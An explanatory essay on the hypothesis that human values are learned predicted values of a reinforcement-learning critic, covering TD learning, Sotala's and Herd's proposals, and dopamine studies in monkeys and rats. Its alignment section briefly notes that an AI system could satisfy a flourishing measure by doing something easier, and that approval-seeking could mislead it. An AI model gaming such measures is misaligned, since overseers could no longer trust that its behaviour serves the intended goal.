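# Whether human values are produced by a learned critic in the brain

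## What a critic is and what the claim says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use it to model how animals learn. Many reinforcement learning systems contain a critic, a part that learns to predict how much reward is still to come.

Kaj Sotala in 2016 and Seth Herd in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) proposed that the human brain has a critic too, and that its output is human values, meaning the things people care about and endorse. On this view, people are born with a small set of innate rewards (sweetness, warmth, perhaps the approval of other people) and come to value things like honesty and freedom through a lifetime of learning from those rewards. A rival view is that genes specify human values directly.

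### The parts of a learner

Reward is a single number that signals to a learner how good the present moment is. The reward function is the rule that turns events into that number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chatbots, gives the example of a thermostat whose reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's designer chose that rule. An animal's genome largely sets its reward function, through innate circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue or an injury to the skin.

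The actor, or policy, is the part that selects actions. The thermostat's policy starts by switching the heater on and off at random. Switching it on in a cold room brings more reward than leaving it off, so over many attempts the policy comes to do so more often. In a brain, the actor might select thoughts as well as movements, for example by continuing to consider a plan or dropping it.

A chess player who wins at move 40 receives one reward, at the end, and it is hard to tell which of the forty moves earned it. A critic helps by giving every position a predicted value, which is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come, usually with later reward counting for less. If move 17 takes the player from a position with a predicted value of 0.4 to one with 0.7, the learner can credit that move without waiting for the end of the game.

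Reward and predicted value can differ. Someone walking home through cold rain to a hot dinner has very little reward at that moment but a high predicted value. At the last spoonful of dinner, reward is high and predicted value is low. An agent that considered only immediate reward would shelter under the nearest awning instead of continuing home to dinner.

Some learners also have a world model, a learned model of how things are and what would follow from an action. Suppose a commuter hears on the radio that the bridge is shut. Every past trip over the bridge went well, so the stored estimate for that road is still high. A driver who used only stored estimates, which is called model-free choice, would have to sit in the queue, perhaps on several mornings, before the estimate fell. In model-based choice, the driver combines the news with a mental map of the town and turns off early on the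 first morning.

Model-based choice can still depend on a critic. Planners can rarely follow an action's consequences to the end, so they look a few steps ahead and then need an estimate of how good the resulting situation is. Herd compares a person planning to a board-game player who examines a few moves and then judges the board. If the comparison is right, a critic influences careful deliberation as well as snap decisions.

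Not every reinforcement learner has a critic. Lambert describes several algorithms for training chatbots that do without one, partly because a critic is a second large network and takes up memory. So the fact that a brain learns from reward does not prove that it has a critic.

### How the critic learns

The critic learns from the gap between its last prediction and what has happened since. This gap is the reward prediction error:

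δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left and s′ is the one it has just entered. V(s) is the old predicted value and V(s′) the new one. The reward received on the way from s to s′ is r. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less: at γ = 0.9, each further step of delay takes a tenth off what remains. The error δ (delta) is positive when things have gone better than predicted, negative when they have gone worse, and zero when the prediction was exactly right. The critic then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α (alpha) of the error, the learning rate:

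V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

As an example of this arithmetic, suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, food arrives with a reward of 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), the learning rate is 0.5, and every predicted value starts at 0. The animal cannot foresee when the light will come on, so the predicted value of the moment before it stays at 0.

On the first trial, the prediction error is 0 until the food arrives. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and adding half of it to the predicted value of the pause raises that value from 0 to 0.5. The predicted value of the light stays at 0 because the pause's predicted value was still 0 when the light ended and the pause began.

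On the second trial, the light is followed by a pause with a predicted value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the light's predicted value rises to 0.25. When the food comes, the error is down to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the pause's value to 0.75. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time when it appears, because it has a predicted value of 0.25 and no earlier signal predicted it.

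| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the food arrives | Predicted value of the light afterwards | Predicted value of the pause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

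The three errors in each row add up to 1 because the predicted values of the light and the pause cancel, leaving only the reward from the food. So the total error per trial stays constant while learning moves it backwards, from the food to the pause and then to the light, which is the earliest moment when the food becomes predictable. If the food fails to arrive after this learning, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Neuroscientists recognised much the same pattern in recordings from dopamine neurons. The error also trains the actor by making the preceding action more likely in future if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative.

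The light ends up with a predicted value of 1, even though it provides no food itself. An animal that could switch the light on would now do so. People who hold that human values come from a critic think we come to value friendship, honesty and freedom in the same way, through much longer chains of prediction.

The same arithmetic also raises a problem for the claim. If the food stops for good, the estimate for the pause falls from 1 to 0.5 on the first trial without food and to 0.25 on the second, and the estimate for the light starts to fall one trial later. A prediction that keeps failing should fade, yet some people keep valuing honesty through years in which it does them serious harm. A defender can answer that other rewards, such as the respect of friends or relief from guilt, keep the estimate up, or that the brain's critic learns much more slowly than the one in this example. The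 first answer depends on which rewards are innate, and there is no settled list of those. Herd looked for hard evidence that social approval is an innate reward rather than a learned one, and knew of none.

### The reward function, the critic and the reward model

Discussions of AI values often confuse the critic with the reward model, which comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable. No programmer can write down a reward function for a good answer. Lambert traces the method to this sort of problem, where people have preferences they often cannot express. Developers therefore show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. This network is the reward model, and it serves as the reward function while the chatbot trains.

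A chatbot in training may also have a critic. According to Lambert, the reward model scores how good a whole answer is, while the critic estimates how much reward remains from a given point in the answer. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. The reward model might give the complete answer a score of 0.8. The critic gives a number after every word, which might be 0.6 after a sensible opening, drop to 0.2 when the chatbot recommends butter, and recover when the next sentence withdraws the advice.

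The reward model learns from a fixed collection of human comparisons, whereas the critic learns from the chatbot's own answers and the scores they received. The critic's estimates therefore change as the chatbot changes. For example, a half-finished answer has a higher predicted value if a better chatbot will finish it.

Each of the three can fail differently. A reward model can inaccurately represent what people want, and Lambert calls its signal a proxy at best. A critic can mispredict reward. A reward function can't be wrong about reward, because it defines reward, but it can reward things that don't serve its purpose. For example, an innate liking for sweetness presumably evolved because sweet foods contain energy, but saccharin satisfies that liking without providing energy.

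Confusing the reward model with the critic would also obscure where the claim places human values. In chatbot training, the information about human values goes into the reward model, which serves as the reward function. The claim about the brain puts human values in the critic and leaves the reward function to much cruder innate circuits. Both could loosely be called "learning values from reward", but in chatbot training human values help determine the reward, whereas the brain would learn them from reward.

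### Three statements in one

The claim that human values come from a critic is really three statements:

- The brain contains a learned critic.
- What people call their preferences, including abstract ones such as freedom, are outputs of that critic.
- Those outputs govern what people do.

The other two statements require the brain to have a critic, but it could have one and the rest of the claim could still be false. A critic that learned to expect food after a light would make the first statement true, in a rat or a person, but it would be no evidence about a value like honesty. Herd acknowledges that the best experimental evidence comes from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, and that applying it to abstract human preferences is an extrapolation.

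A critic outputs only a number, which cannot by itself represent a preference for freedom. The concept of freedom belongs to the world model, and the critic would add a high predicted value for situations and plans that involve it. On this reading, a person values freedom if they have the concept and their critic has learned to rate it highly. In the boldest version of the idea in Herd, when somebody says that they value freedom, their brain's representation of freedom triggers a release of dopamine.

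The claim would be false if, for example, people learned from parents and books what honesty is and that it is good, then applied the lesson by reasoning, without predicting reward. Another difficulty is that people sometimes act against values they endorse. A smoker who wants to quit may light a cigarette anyway. If a critic governed the choice, it presumably predicted a higher value for smoking the cigarette than for going without. Still, most people would say that she values quitting. To count her wish to quit as a critic's output too, one has to suppose that the thought of being a non-smoker also has a high predicted value, but a lower one than the cigarette had on this occasion. That may be right, but it means that one cannot identify a person's values simply from whichever option scored highest at the time.

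Herd describes two ways a critic could govern behaviour. When people plan, the critic estimates how good a foreseen outcome would be. When they act without planning, they follow habits that the critic trained earlier. The critic has weaker control over habits, because a habitual action can run its course without involving the critic. Someone who sets out for the post office on a Saturday and finds herself on the road to work still wants to go to the post office. Herd accepts that the critic does not determine everything, but estimates that it governs the vast majority of mammalian behaviour, which is an expert's guess rather than a measurement.

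### Learned values and specified values

A liking for sugar seems fairly easy for a genome to specify, because taste receptors grow in the same place in every infant and development can connect them to whatever circuit produces reward. A liking for freedom seems much harder to specify, because nothing in an embryo corresponds to freedom. A child acquires the concept years later, from language and experience, in a form that differs somewhat from one person to the next. The genome would have to contain instructions for finding a concept that does not exist yet. Herd adds that evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, and takes this as a reason to think that evolution works through a few innate rewards and leaves the rest to learning.

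If genes fixed human values directly, upbringing should make little difference to them. But if a critic learns them, two people with the same reward function can end up with different values because they had different experiences. For example, if two children find approval equally rewarding, but one grows up in a household that praises speaking out and the other in one that praises obedience, their critics would come to rate a public quarrel differently. Agreement between people is harder to interpret. Nearly everyone values friends, but this could be because genes specify it or because almost any childhood teaches a critic with human innate rewards to value friends.

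Someone who must give an AI system values faces the same choice. Specifying values directly means finding a correct definition of honesty or human welfare and writing it into the system. The reliance on reward models suggests that this is hard even when the goal is only a good answer. If human values come from a critic, then a simple reward function and long experience have already produced creatures that care about honesty, and a designer could try to repeat the process. But the experience matters as much as the reward function, so human-like rewards without anything like a human childhood might produce values that no human has.

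Herd has a more practical interest in the question. If one part of a system held its values and controlled its behaviour, engineers could inspect those values there and perhaps correct them. They would still have to decide which values to put there and worry about those values drifting afterwards.

How much of this holds depends on which of the three statements are true. If the brain has no critic, engineers can still build one, but without a human precedent. If there is a critic but abstract values lie outside it, an AI system built on the same plan might learn to predict comfort and company very well but never learn to value honesty. If the critic's outputs do not govern behaviour, engineers could set all of them correctly without changing the system's habits.

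## Two statements of the claim: Sotala in 2016 and Herd in 2023

Sotala and Herd both identified human values with predicted value, but they were working on different problems. Sotala wanted AI systems that learn the values of the people around them, so he needed to know what such a system should look for. Herd wanted an AI system with its own critic, which engineers could adjust.

### Why preference orderings fall short

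Economists usually describe what people want with a preference ordering, in which a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. If the preferences meet certain consistency rules, a single utility function can represent them. An economist can infer this function from observed choices without asking for reasons. Real people break the consistency rules, but Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, considered this far from the most serious problem. He was more troubled that the approach leaves out the reasons for people's preferences.

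One of Sotala's examples is a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats. A drug addict, like the smoker who wants to quit, may wish not to want the drug, but the choice to take it doesn't reveal that wish. Sotala also objects that a preference ordering doesn't model how values change, and that it ignores experience, so something people crave without enjoying counts as much as something they crave and enjoy.

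Sotala's example of extending values to new situations comes from property law. American law traditionally gave landowners the space above their land without any upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any farmer sue an airline for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. The decision seems sensible because landowners lost very little and everyone gained a new way to travel. But recognising this requires knowing why people wanted the space above their land, perhaps to add a storey or to keep out a neighbour's balcony. An AI system that had learned only the preference for unlimited ownership would have had no grounds for allowing the flights.

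### Concepts that carry feeling

Sotala's own definition starts from evolution. An animal cannot observe its lifetime reproductive success, so it cannot learn to maximise it directly. Natural selection instead favours reward functions that tend to lead to reproductive success. In 2009 Satinder Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing to increase their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them for learning simple skills in that half, because they needed those skills to increase their fitness later. Sotala uses this to explain why play and curiosity could be rewarding in themselves. A longer list of innate rewards makes it more plausible that a critic could learn human values from them, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because a defender can explain a value that doesn't fit by adding another innate reward.

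A learner also has to recognise which situations are alike. If four different doors lead to a pantry containing food, it is useful to have one concept for standing at any of them, with one predicted value, even if the doors look nothing alike. Sotala found something similar in a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program represented screens with similar predicted values in similar ways, even when some looked different.

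He therefore defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received reward, and that the person comes to value for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of the predicted value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. For example, a woman's concept of honesty might cover the time her parents praised her for owning up to a broken vase and the time a friend trusted her with a secret. Honesty now feels good to her, and she leans towards honest options without remembering either occasion.

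Sotala cites several studies in which feelings predict behaviour or opinions. In one, teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. But this would be true on almost any theory in which feelings matter. Feelings also change with circumstances, as a predicted value should. For example, a familiar route home can become frightening at night, and rats short of salt start to like intensely salty tastes. His most specific evidence is the way fear spreads. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest the zoo. This closely resembles how predicted value moved back from the food to the light in the earlier example. However, the snake example comes from a book on therapy rather than a measurement of learning.

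Sotala extends the account to morality using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, using two forms of contraception, and are happy about it. Most people condemned them immediately, and some cited birth defects, which the story had made very unlikely. Sotala's explanation is that the concept of incest carries a strong bad feeling, possibly because people develop a sexual aversion to those they grew up with. If that aversion is innate, though, the example also fits the rival view that genes specify some values fairly directly.

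Sotala knew that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and that predicted value might not lie entirely in liking. He focused on liking because of what he called a preliminary conjecture that the values that matter most to people are those they enjoy fulfilling. The conjecture is a judgement about which values an AI system should learn, and it does not settle where the brain represents predicted value.

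### Values that outlive their original reward

Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which people keep even if the link to the original reward is cut, from instrumental values, which then lose their appeal. Suppose two boys learn the piano because their grandmother praises them. After she dies, one plays for the rest of his life and the other never plays again. Playing had become an intrinsic value for the first boy but remained instrumental for the second. Sotala gives no rule for predicting whether a value will become intrinsic.

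An experiment with rats suggests how a value could persist after its reward loses its appeal. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes how Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar water with a chemical that made them sick, so that the sugar water was no longer attractive. Even so, the rats pressed a lever to see the cue alone.

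In another experiment, Robert Rescorla trained animals to associate a visual cue with food, and later a tone with the cue but never with the food itself. After he made the food unattractive, the animals stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli concludes that a cue paired directly with food is partly a means to the food and partly an end in itself, whereas the tone had become only an end. So Sotala's split looks more like a matter of degree. A value may even become more independent the further it is from the original reward, which would help a theory about honesty. But Rescorla measured only the animals' learned reaction to the tone, and no one has yet tested whether they would work to hear it once the food was unattractive.

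The rats may have kept pressing the lever only because their critics had stored a high predicted value for the cue, and the rats had not yet experienced the cue without a good outcome often enough to correct that prediction. Animals stop working for a learned reward if it appears often enough without any innate reward. If the first boy's love of the piano works the same way, it should eventually fade unless playing brings other rewards, such as the pleasure of the music.

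Nearly all of this evidence concerns lights and tones. Rigoli suggests how it might extend to something like respect for tradition. In Rigoli's example, a child receives approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. The child's brain infers what these have in common, and the child starts to pursue tradition in new situations. This is close to Sotala's idea of a concept that abstracts over rewarded situations, though Rigoli, writing nine years later, still calls it speculative.

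### A recipe for learning someone's values

Sotala used his definition to sketch how an AI system could learn what a person values:

1. The system finds out what the person finds rewarding. This includes food and the absence of pain, but also emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps needs such as autonomy. Researchers would not have to complete the list themselves, because the system could discover other sources of reward.
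2. It maps the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them.
3. It uses this map to rank possible outcomes, in much the way the person's brain would.
4. If it is unsure about an outcome, it simulates the person living in it, estimates how much reward they would receive, and works out how they would come to value it.
5. If the person's values conflict, it predicts how they would resolve the conflict. Haidt describes people who feel that abortion is wrong when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman, and who go back and forth until one side feels right. The system could simulate this process, or point out considerations the person had missed.
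6. It judges its own actions by the person's values. If they would disapprove of the system rewriting their brain to give them more reward, it must not do so.

The fourth step would be dangerous without the sixth. Suppose the system considers a future in which everyone flatters the person all day. The person might find that very rewarding and come to value it, so the fourth step could rate it highly even if the idea would horrify them now. The sixth step protects their present values, but only if the system has learned those values correctly.

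Sotala also thinks a person may have no single final set of values, because the order in which they consider moral dilemmas can affect their conclusions. He suggests the system could nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their existing values allow it, and perhaps nudge whole populations towards values that most people could accept. This could help settle disagreements. But a system that both measures and changes people's values could make its own mistakes hard to detect, because people might come to agree with them.

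Sotala added an evaluation of the framework after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper lacked one. He admits that the framework is not specific enough to make novel predictions. He also says it would have failed to predict a known result, that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, judging mainly by the total good and harm. He adds that he had not examined the neuroscience in depth, and that the brain might have several reinforcement learning mechanisms rather than one.

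The framework also does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it does not explain why the addict keeps using the drug anyway. Sotala thought this might require separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward. The gap is significant because inner conflict was one of his main complaints about preference orderings.

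### From animal dopamine to human preferences

Herd tied the idea more closely to dopamine, which neuroscientists can measure. *Human preferences as RL critic values* begins with experiments on dopamine in animals. If a light predicts food only half the time, the dopamine response to the light is about half as large, and about half of the usual response to the food remains. This is roughly what a critic would compute. Herd then cites brain scans that show activity consistent with dopamine release when people receive money or social rewards. He also cites a finding that monkeys' dopamine neurons respond when the monkeys are about to learn how much water they will get, even though knowing doesn't change the amount. From this evidence, he proposes that all human decisions use the same computation.

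Herd acknowledges this extrapolation, which is large. The monkeys' information was still about water. Money is more abstract, and a 2004 review of brain scans by Montague, Hyman and Cohen found that activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine, rose with the amount of money. But people exchange money for food and comfort throughout their lives, so it may be fairly easy for a critic to learn about. A brain area's activity can also track a reward without that area having made the decision. Herd cites no experiment in which thinking about freedom released dopamine.

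He credits an earlier version of the idea to the neuroscientist Read Montague, whose popular book *Why Choose This Book?* came out in 2006. According to a review in American Scientist (2007), Montague thought that the ability to value arbitrary things gave humans a "behavioral superpower": "we can choose to veto our instincts for survival based on an idea". The reviewer describes monkeys whose dopamine response moved from a slice of apple to the click of the apple dispenser, and adds that in humans the chain can continue until an idea motivates someone more strongly than food does. The reviewer also complained that the book contained little about how neural circuits work.

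A hunger strike is an awkward example for the critic theory because someone who starves to death will have very little future reward. If a critic makes the striker continue, its prediction is probably badly wrong, perhaps because standing firm has always earned respect before. In *Free to Choose*, a 2007 *Scientific American* column on Montague's book, Michael Shermer argues instead that ideas take over the role of the reward signals that feed into dopamine neurons. He applies this to the members of the Heaven's Gate cult, who killed themselves believing that a spaceship was waiting for them near a comet.

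Herd says that his theory and Montague's are the same, but the two explanations differ. A mistaken prediction should fade with experience, but an idea that has itself become a reward involves no prediction to correct. If ideas can become rewards, the reward function includes more than innate rewards, and some human values would come from outside the critic.

### Distant rewards and subgoals

Herd thinks a powerful critic would make people more capable as well as giving them values. Someone writing software may wait months for any real reward. In the meantime, a critic can assign a high predicted value to steps such as breaking the problem into pieces and writing a function that solves one of them. Herd suggests that subgoals like these and values like freedom may lie on a continuum, differing in how much value the critic assigns them and in which contexts.

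Distant harms pose the same problem as the chess player's distant win. In the *Dorcas Cummings Lecture*, Montague (2018) gave the example of a bug that wanders out of a cage on a table, falls off the table's edge and bumps its head. Every path beyond the door leads to a fall, so the bug needs to learn to avoid the door as well as the edge.

Montague and colleagues had earlier described how dopamine might help people choose subgoals. On this hypothesis, the prefrontal cortex holds the current goal and protects it from distractions. When something better than expected turns up, a burst of dopamine opens a gate that lets in a new goal. For example, a shopper waiting in a long queue might see another till open and make reaching it the new goal. The same burst would teach the brain to associate an opening till with that goal, making the switch easier next time. Computer models have learned tasks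 in this way, so the mechanism could work, but they don't show that people use it to pursue freedom.

Rigoli sees a similar benefit in learned rewards. Planning every move through to its final consequences takes too much computation, so it helps to treat something like money as good in itself. But people who do this may keep pursuing money when it no longer gets them anything they want.

### Could a critic satisfy itself by daydreaming?

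If thinking about freedom releases dopamine, a person could apparently reward themselves by lying in bed and thinking about freedom. This would be a form of wireheading, which means getting the reward signal without the outcomes it was meant to track. Herd raises the problem himself and admits such a system would be dysfunctional.

The prediction error shows how learning could prevent this. Suppose the thought of freedom has a predicted value of 0.8, the person's ordinary state has a predicted value of 0, and there is no discounting. When the thought begins, the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. When it ends and nothing has happened, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The two errors cancel, but the first would still encourage the person to start daydreaming again. At a learning rate of 0.5, however, the predicted value of the thought falls to 0.4 after one daydream and 0.2 after two, so the error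 at the start of each daydream shrinks too. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) makes the related point that as predictions of real rewards rise, only a better reward produces the same dopamine signal.

But this solution requires the critic to distinguish idle thoughts from serious plans. If both used the same predicted value, a few daydreams about freedom would make the person stop caring about freedom. Herd notes that rodents can learn that a red light predicts food unless a blue light is also on. A person's awareness that they are only imagining something could work like the blue light.

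A commenter on Herd's post replied that this explanation solved neither the problem of how a critic learns abstract values nor the problem of how it distinguishes reality from imagination. The commenter feared that any weakness in the system would quickly get out of control, as with heroin. The blue light does seem to help with the second problem, if the brain has a reliable sign that it is only imagining. But planning also involves imagination, so a critic that ignored every imagined outcome would be useless for planning. The critic would have to learn the subtler difference between imagining an outcome and having a plan that is likely to produce it.

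Herd's main reply is that real outcomes eventually correct the critic. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be very hungry by the evening. Someone who argues about freedom on the internet for months may lose their job and run out of money, and then place less value on freedom, or at least on arguing about it. He adds that the brain probably represents imagined things more weakly than real ones, so real rewards and punishments always have the stronger influence.

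The reply works well for the meat, because hunger is innately unpleasant, arrives within hours and has a fairly clear cause. It is less convincing for freedom. When someone loses a job after months of arguing online, the critic has to determine whether the cause was the idea of freedom, the arguing, the employer or the economy. Hunger strikes are also hard to reconcile with the claim that real punishments always have the stronger influence, since strikers continue despite feeling real hunger every day.

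Evidence on how learned rewards fade is mixed. Rigoli reports that animals stop working for a learned reward that no longer leads to an innate one, which supports Herd. But in simple conditioning, a faded response can return when the animal moves to a different place, so the original learning may survive. People also tend to acquire their ethical values by adolescence and largely keep them as adults, so if experience corrects abstract values, it often does so very slowly.

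Some thoughts might also be rewards in themselves. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* includes "mental events" among possible rewards. If enjoying a daydream is a reward, like enjoying a song, then no prediction has failed, so the critic has nothing to correct. Only competition from other rewards, such as dinner, would limit the daydreaming.

So Herd's reply explains why people with critics would not usually daydream until they starved, but it does not show that a critic could keep abstract values accurate. Herd supported the step to abstract thought partly with a study he remembered, in which rats or mice exploring a new cage had bursts of dopamine activity about once a second, even without physical or social rewards. He could not find the paper when he wrote the comment, and said he would change his mind if he had misremembered it.

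### Social motives as an anchor

The same commenter preferred the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that innate motives to share and cooperate drive most of the open-ended things humans do. Chimpanzees differ strongly from humans in these motives, which suggests that the motives may be built in. On this view, fixed social motives keep people in touch with reality even when they care about new and abstract things.

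Rigoli sees evidence of innate social motives in very young children, who spontaneously help others and seek closeness with adults in every culture studied. Herd thought an innate reward for approval was probably real, but he also suggested that children could learn to value approval because it so often comes with food and shelter. He thought a critic could learn to value about as much either way.

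Innate social rewards and a critic are compatible, since the critic could learn from approval as it learns from food. Approval could also correct some mistakes faster than hunger does, because friends can show disapproval within seconds. But approval reflects what friends think, and friends can be wrong. The commenter recognised this danger and described groups, including cults, whose members reinforce each other's beliefs until those beliefs conflict with survival. Rewarding an AI system for winning human approval could therefore keep it attentive to people without making its beliefs or values accurate.

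### Editing the critic

Herd proposes using the critic for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Engineers would start with a system that already understood the world fairly well but was still under human control. They would ask it to think about human flourishing, for example, which would activate its representations of that concept. Then they would press what Herd calls a "set value to max" button, which would strengthen the connections from all the active representations to the critic.

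The critic would now give a high predicted value to plans involving human flourishing, so the system would favour them whenever it thought ahead. Over time, the critic would also train new habits. Herd thinks this would be much better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the system had learned from it. He also thinks it might work in an AI system even if human brains work differently.

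But the button would affect every active representation. Suppose the request activates three: human flourishing, pictures of smiling families, and the engineer who is asking. Strengthening all three connections would make the system value the pictures and the engineer's requests too. Engineers could evoke the concept in many ways and strengthen only the representations that were active every time. But they would still need to know whether the remaining representation meant flourishing or something that usually accompanies it, such as happiness.

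This is part of the interpretability problem, which Herd lists among the things his proposal does not solve. Another problem on his list is deciding what people really want, since the button only makes the system value whatever concept the engineers have chosen. Herd thinks that letting a system choose its own subgoals would make it more capable, but he calls this "terrifyingly dangerous" because there is no clear boundary between subgoals and final goals.

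Another difficulty is that dopamine responses depend on recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has recently received at most four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has sometimes received ten. Herd infers that humans do not maximise any single quantity. If an AI system's critic worked the same way, setting a value to its maximum would not give it a fixed priority.

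The last unsolved problem Herd lists is that values, and the representations they depend on, may drift after the engineers have set them. The correction that would stop the system from daydreaming could also cause such drift. Suppose engineers raise the predicted value of human flourishing to 1, but promoting it brings the system an average reward of only 0.2 and no later reward. At a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted value would fall to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3.

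Engineers could stop the critic from learning after the edit, but then it could not correct its mistakes or learn to value anything new. They could instead change the reward function so that promoting human flourishing brought more reward, but they would need a measure of flourishing that the system could not score well on by doing something easier.

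## Dopamine recordings and whether the brain has a critic

Most of the evidence that the brain contains a critic comes from dopamine neurons. These cells sit in the midbrain and send fibres to many other areas, including the frontal cortex and the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain. On the standard theory, dopamine neurons carry the reward prediction error, and another part of the brain, the critic, supplies the predicted values used to compute it. The evidence for a critic is therefore indirect. If dopamine neurons stop responding to a reward once the animal expects it, something in the brain must be predicting the reward.

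### Recordings from monkeys

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his collaborators recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. When a monkey touched a piece of apple or received a drop of fruit juice, 55 to 80% of the neurons fired a short burst. The burst looked much the same for apple as for juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not cause a burst.

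In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. At first the monkey's dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After several days of training they fired when the light came on, and the juice no longer had any effect. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing rate fell well below normal when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room changed at that moment, so the fall must have come from the monkey's expectation. Juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again. Firing also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early, presumably because the monkey was no longer expecting any.

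Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that a simple learning program behaves in nearly the same way. They gave it two cues, at time steps 10 and 20, and a reward at step 60. During training, its prediction error moved from the reward to the first cue, as in the example of the light and the food. When they withheld the reward partway through training, the error turned sharply negative at step 60.

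To get this result, they had to assume that the brain divides the time after a cue into separate steps and stores a prediction for each. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents this time. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

They also saw that an animal can learn only a limited amount from a single number. An animal that learns only that things went better than expected, and not in what way, might look for food when it is thirsty. They concluded that other brain systems probably keep track of what kind of reward has arrived.

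Dopamine responses do seem to measure what a reward is worth to the animal, rather than its physical size. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports recordings from 83 dopamine neurons in monkeys watching cues for gambles. One cue meant an equal chance of 0.1 or 0.4 ml of juice, another 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and a third 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so neurons that measured only volume should have responded equally to all three wins. Instead, their responses reflected how much a little extra juice was worth to the monkey at each amount, as estimated from its choices. This helps the theory that human values come from a critic, since a critic would need a common scale of worth to compare dinner with honesty.

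### Making rats learn what they would have ignored

Recordings show that dopamine accompanies prediction errors, but they can't show that it causes learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it does, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound means sugar water, and a flashing light is then added to the sound, the rat learns little about the light. The sound already predicts a reward of 1 and the sugar water brings a reward of 1, so the prediction error is 0 and the light gets no credit.

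The researchers first trained rats for about two weeks to put their heads into a port for sugar water when they heard a sound. For the next four days, a light came on with the sound. In the main group, the researchers had given the rats' dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser could make them fire. Each time one of these rats got sugar water, a one-second train of laser pulses made the neurons fire, as if the sugar had been better than expected. One control group got the same pulses but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but got the pulses between trials.

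The next day the researchers presented the flashing light alone, without sugar. On the first trial, the main group spent more time at the port than either control group. Averaged over all three trials, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the main result depends heavily on the first trial.

A second pair of experiments gave stronger results. Rats that had learned to expect sugar water received plain water instead, and later nothing. Control rats quickly lost interest in the port. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sugar was due kept returning to the port for longer, and some of the difference remained a day later without stimulation. Other researchers have done the reverse. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes experiments in which inhibiting dopamine neurons imitated a negative prediction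 error.

The laser might have been a reward in itself. Mice will press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and according to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some keep pressing even when the stimulation comes with a shock to the feet. To test this, Steinberg and colleagues gave rats sugar water in two flavours and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one of the two. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the laser had apparently not made the sugar water more rewarding.

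But this is a slight problem for the critic theory too. If dopamine trains a critic, repeated bursts after tasting grape should have raised its predicted value, and a rat given a free choice should then have drunk more of it.

Later experiments make the same difficulty more serious. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned how events were related, with and without reward. The rats linked the cues that came before the stimulation to whatever came next, whether that was a reward or another neutral cue, but the cues did not gain value. On this evidence, dopamine drives learning about which events follow others, which is what a world model represents, as well as or even instead of learning about how good things are.

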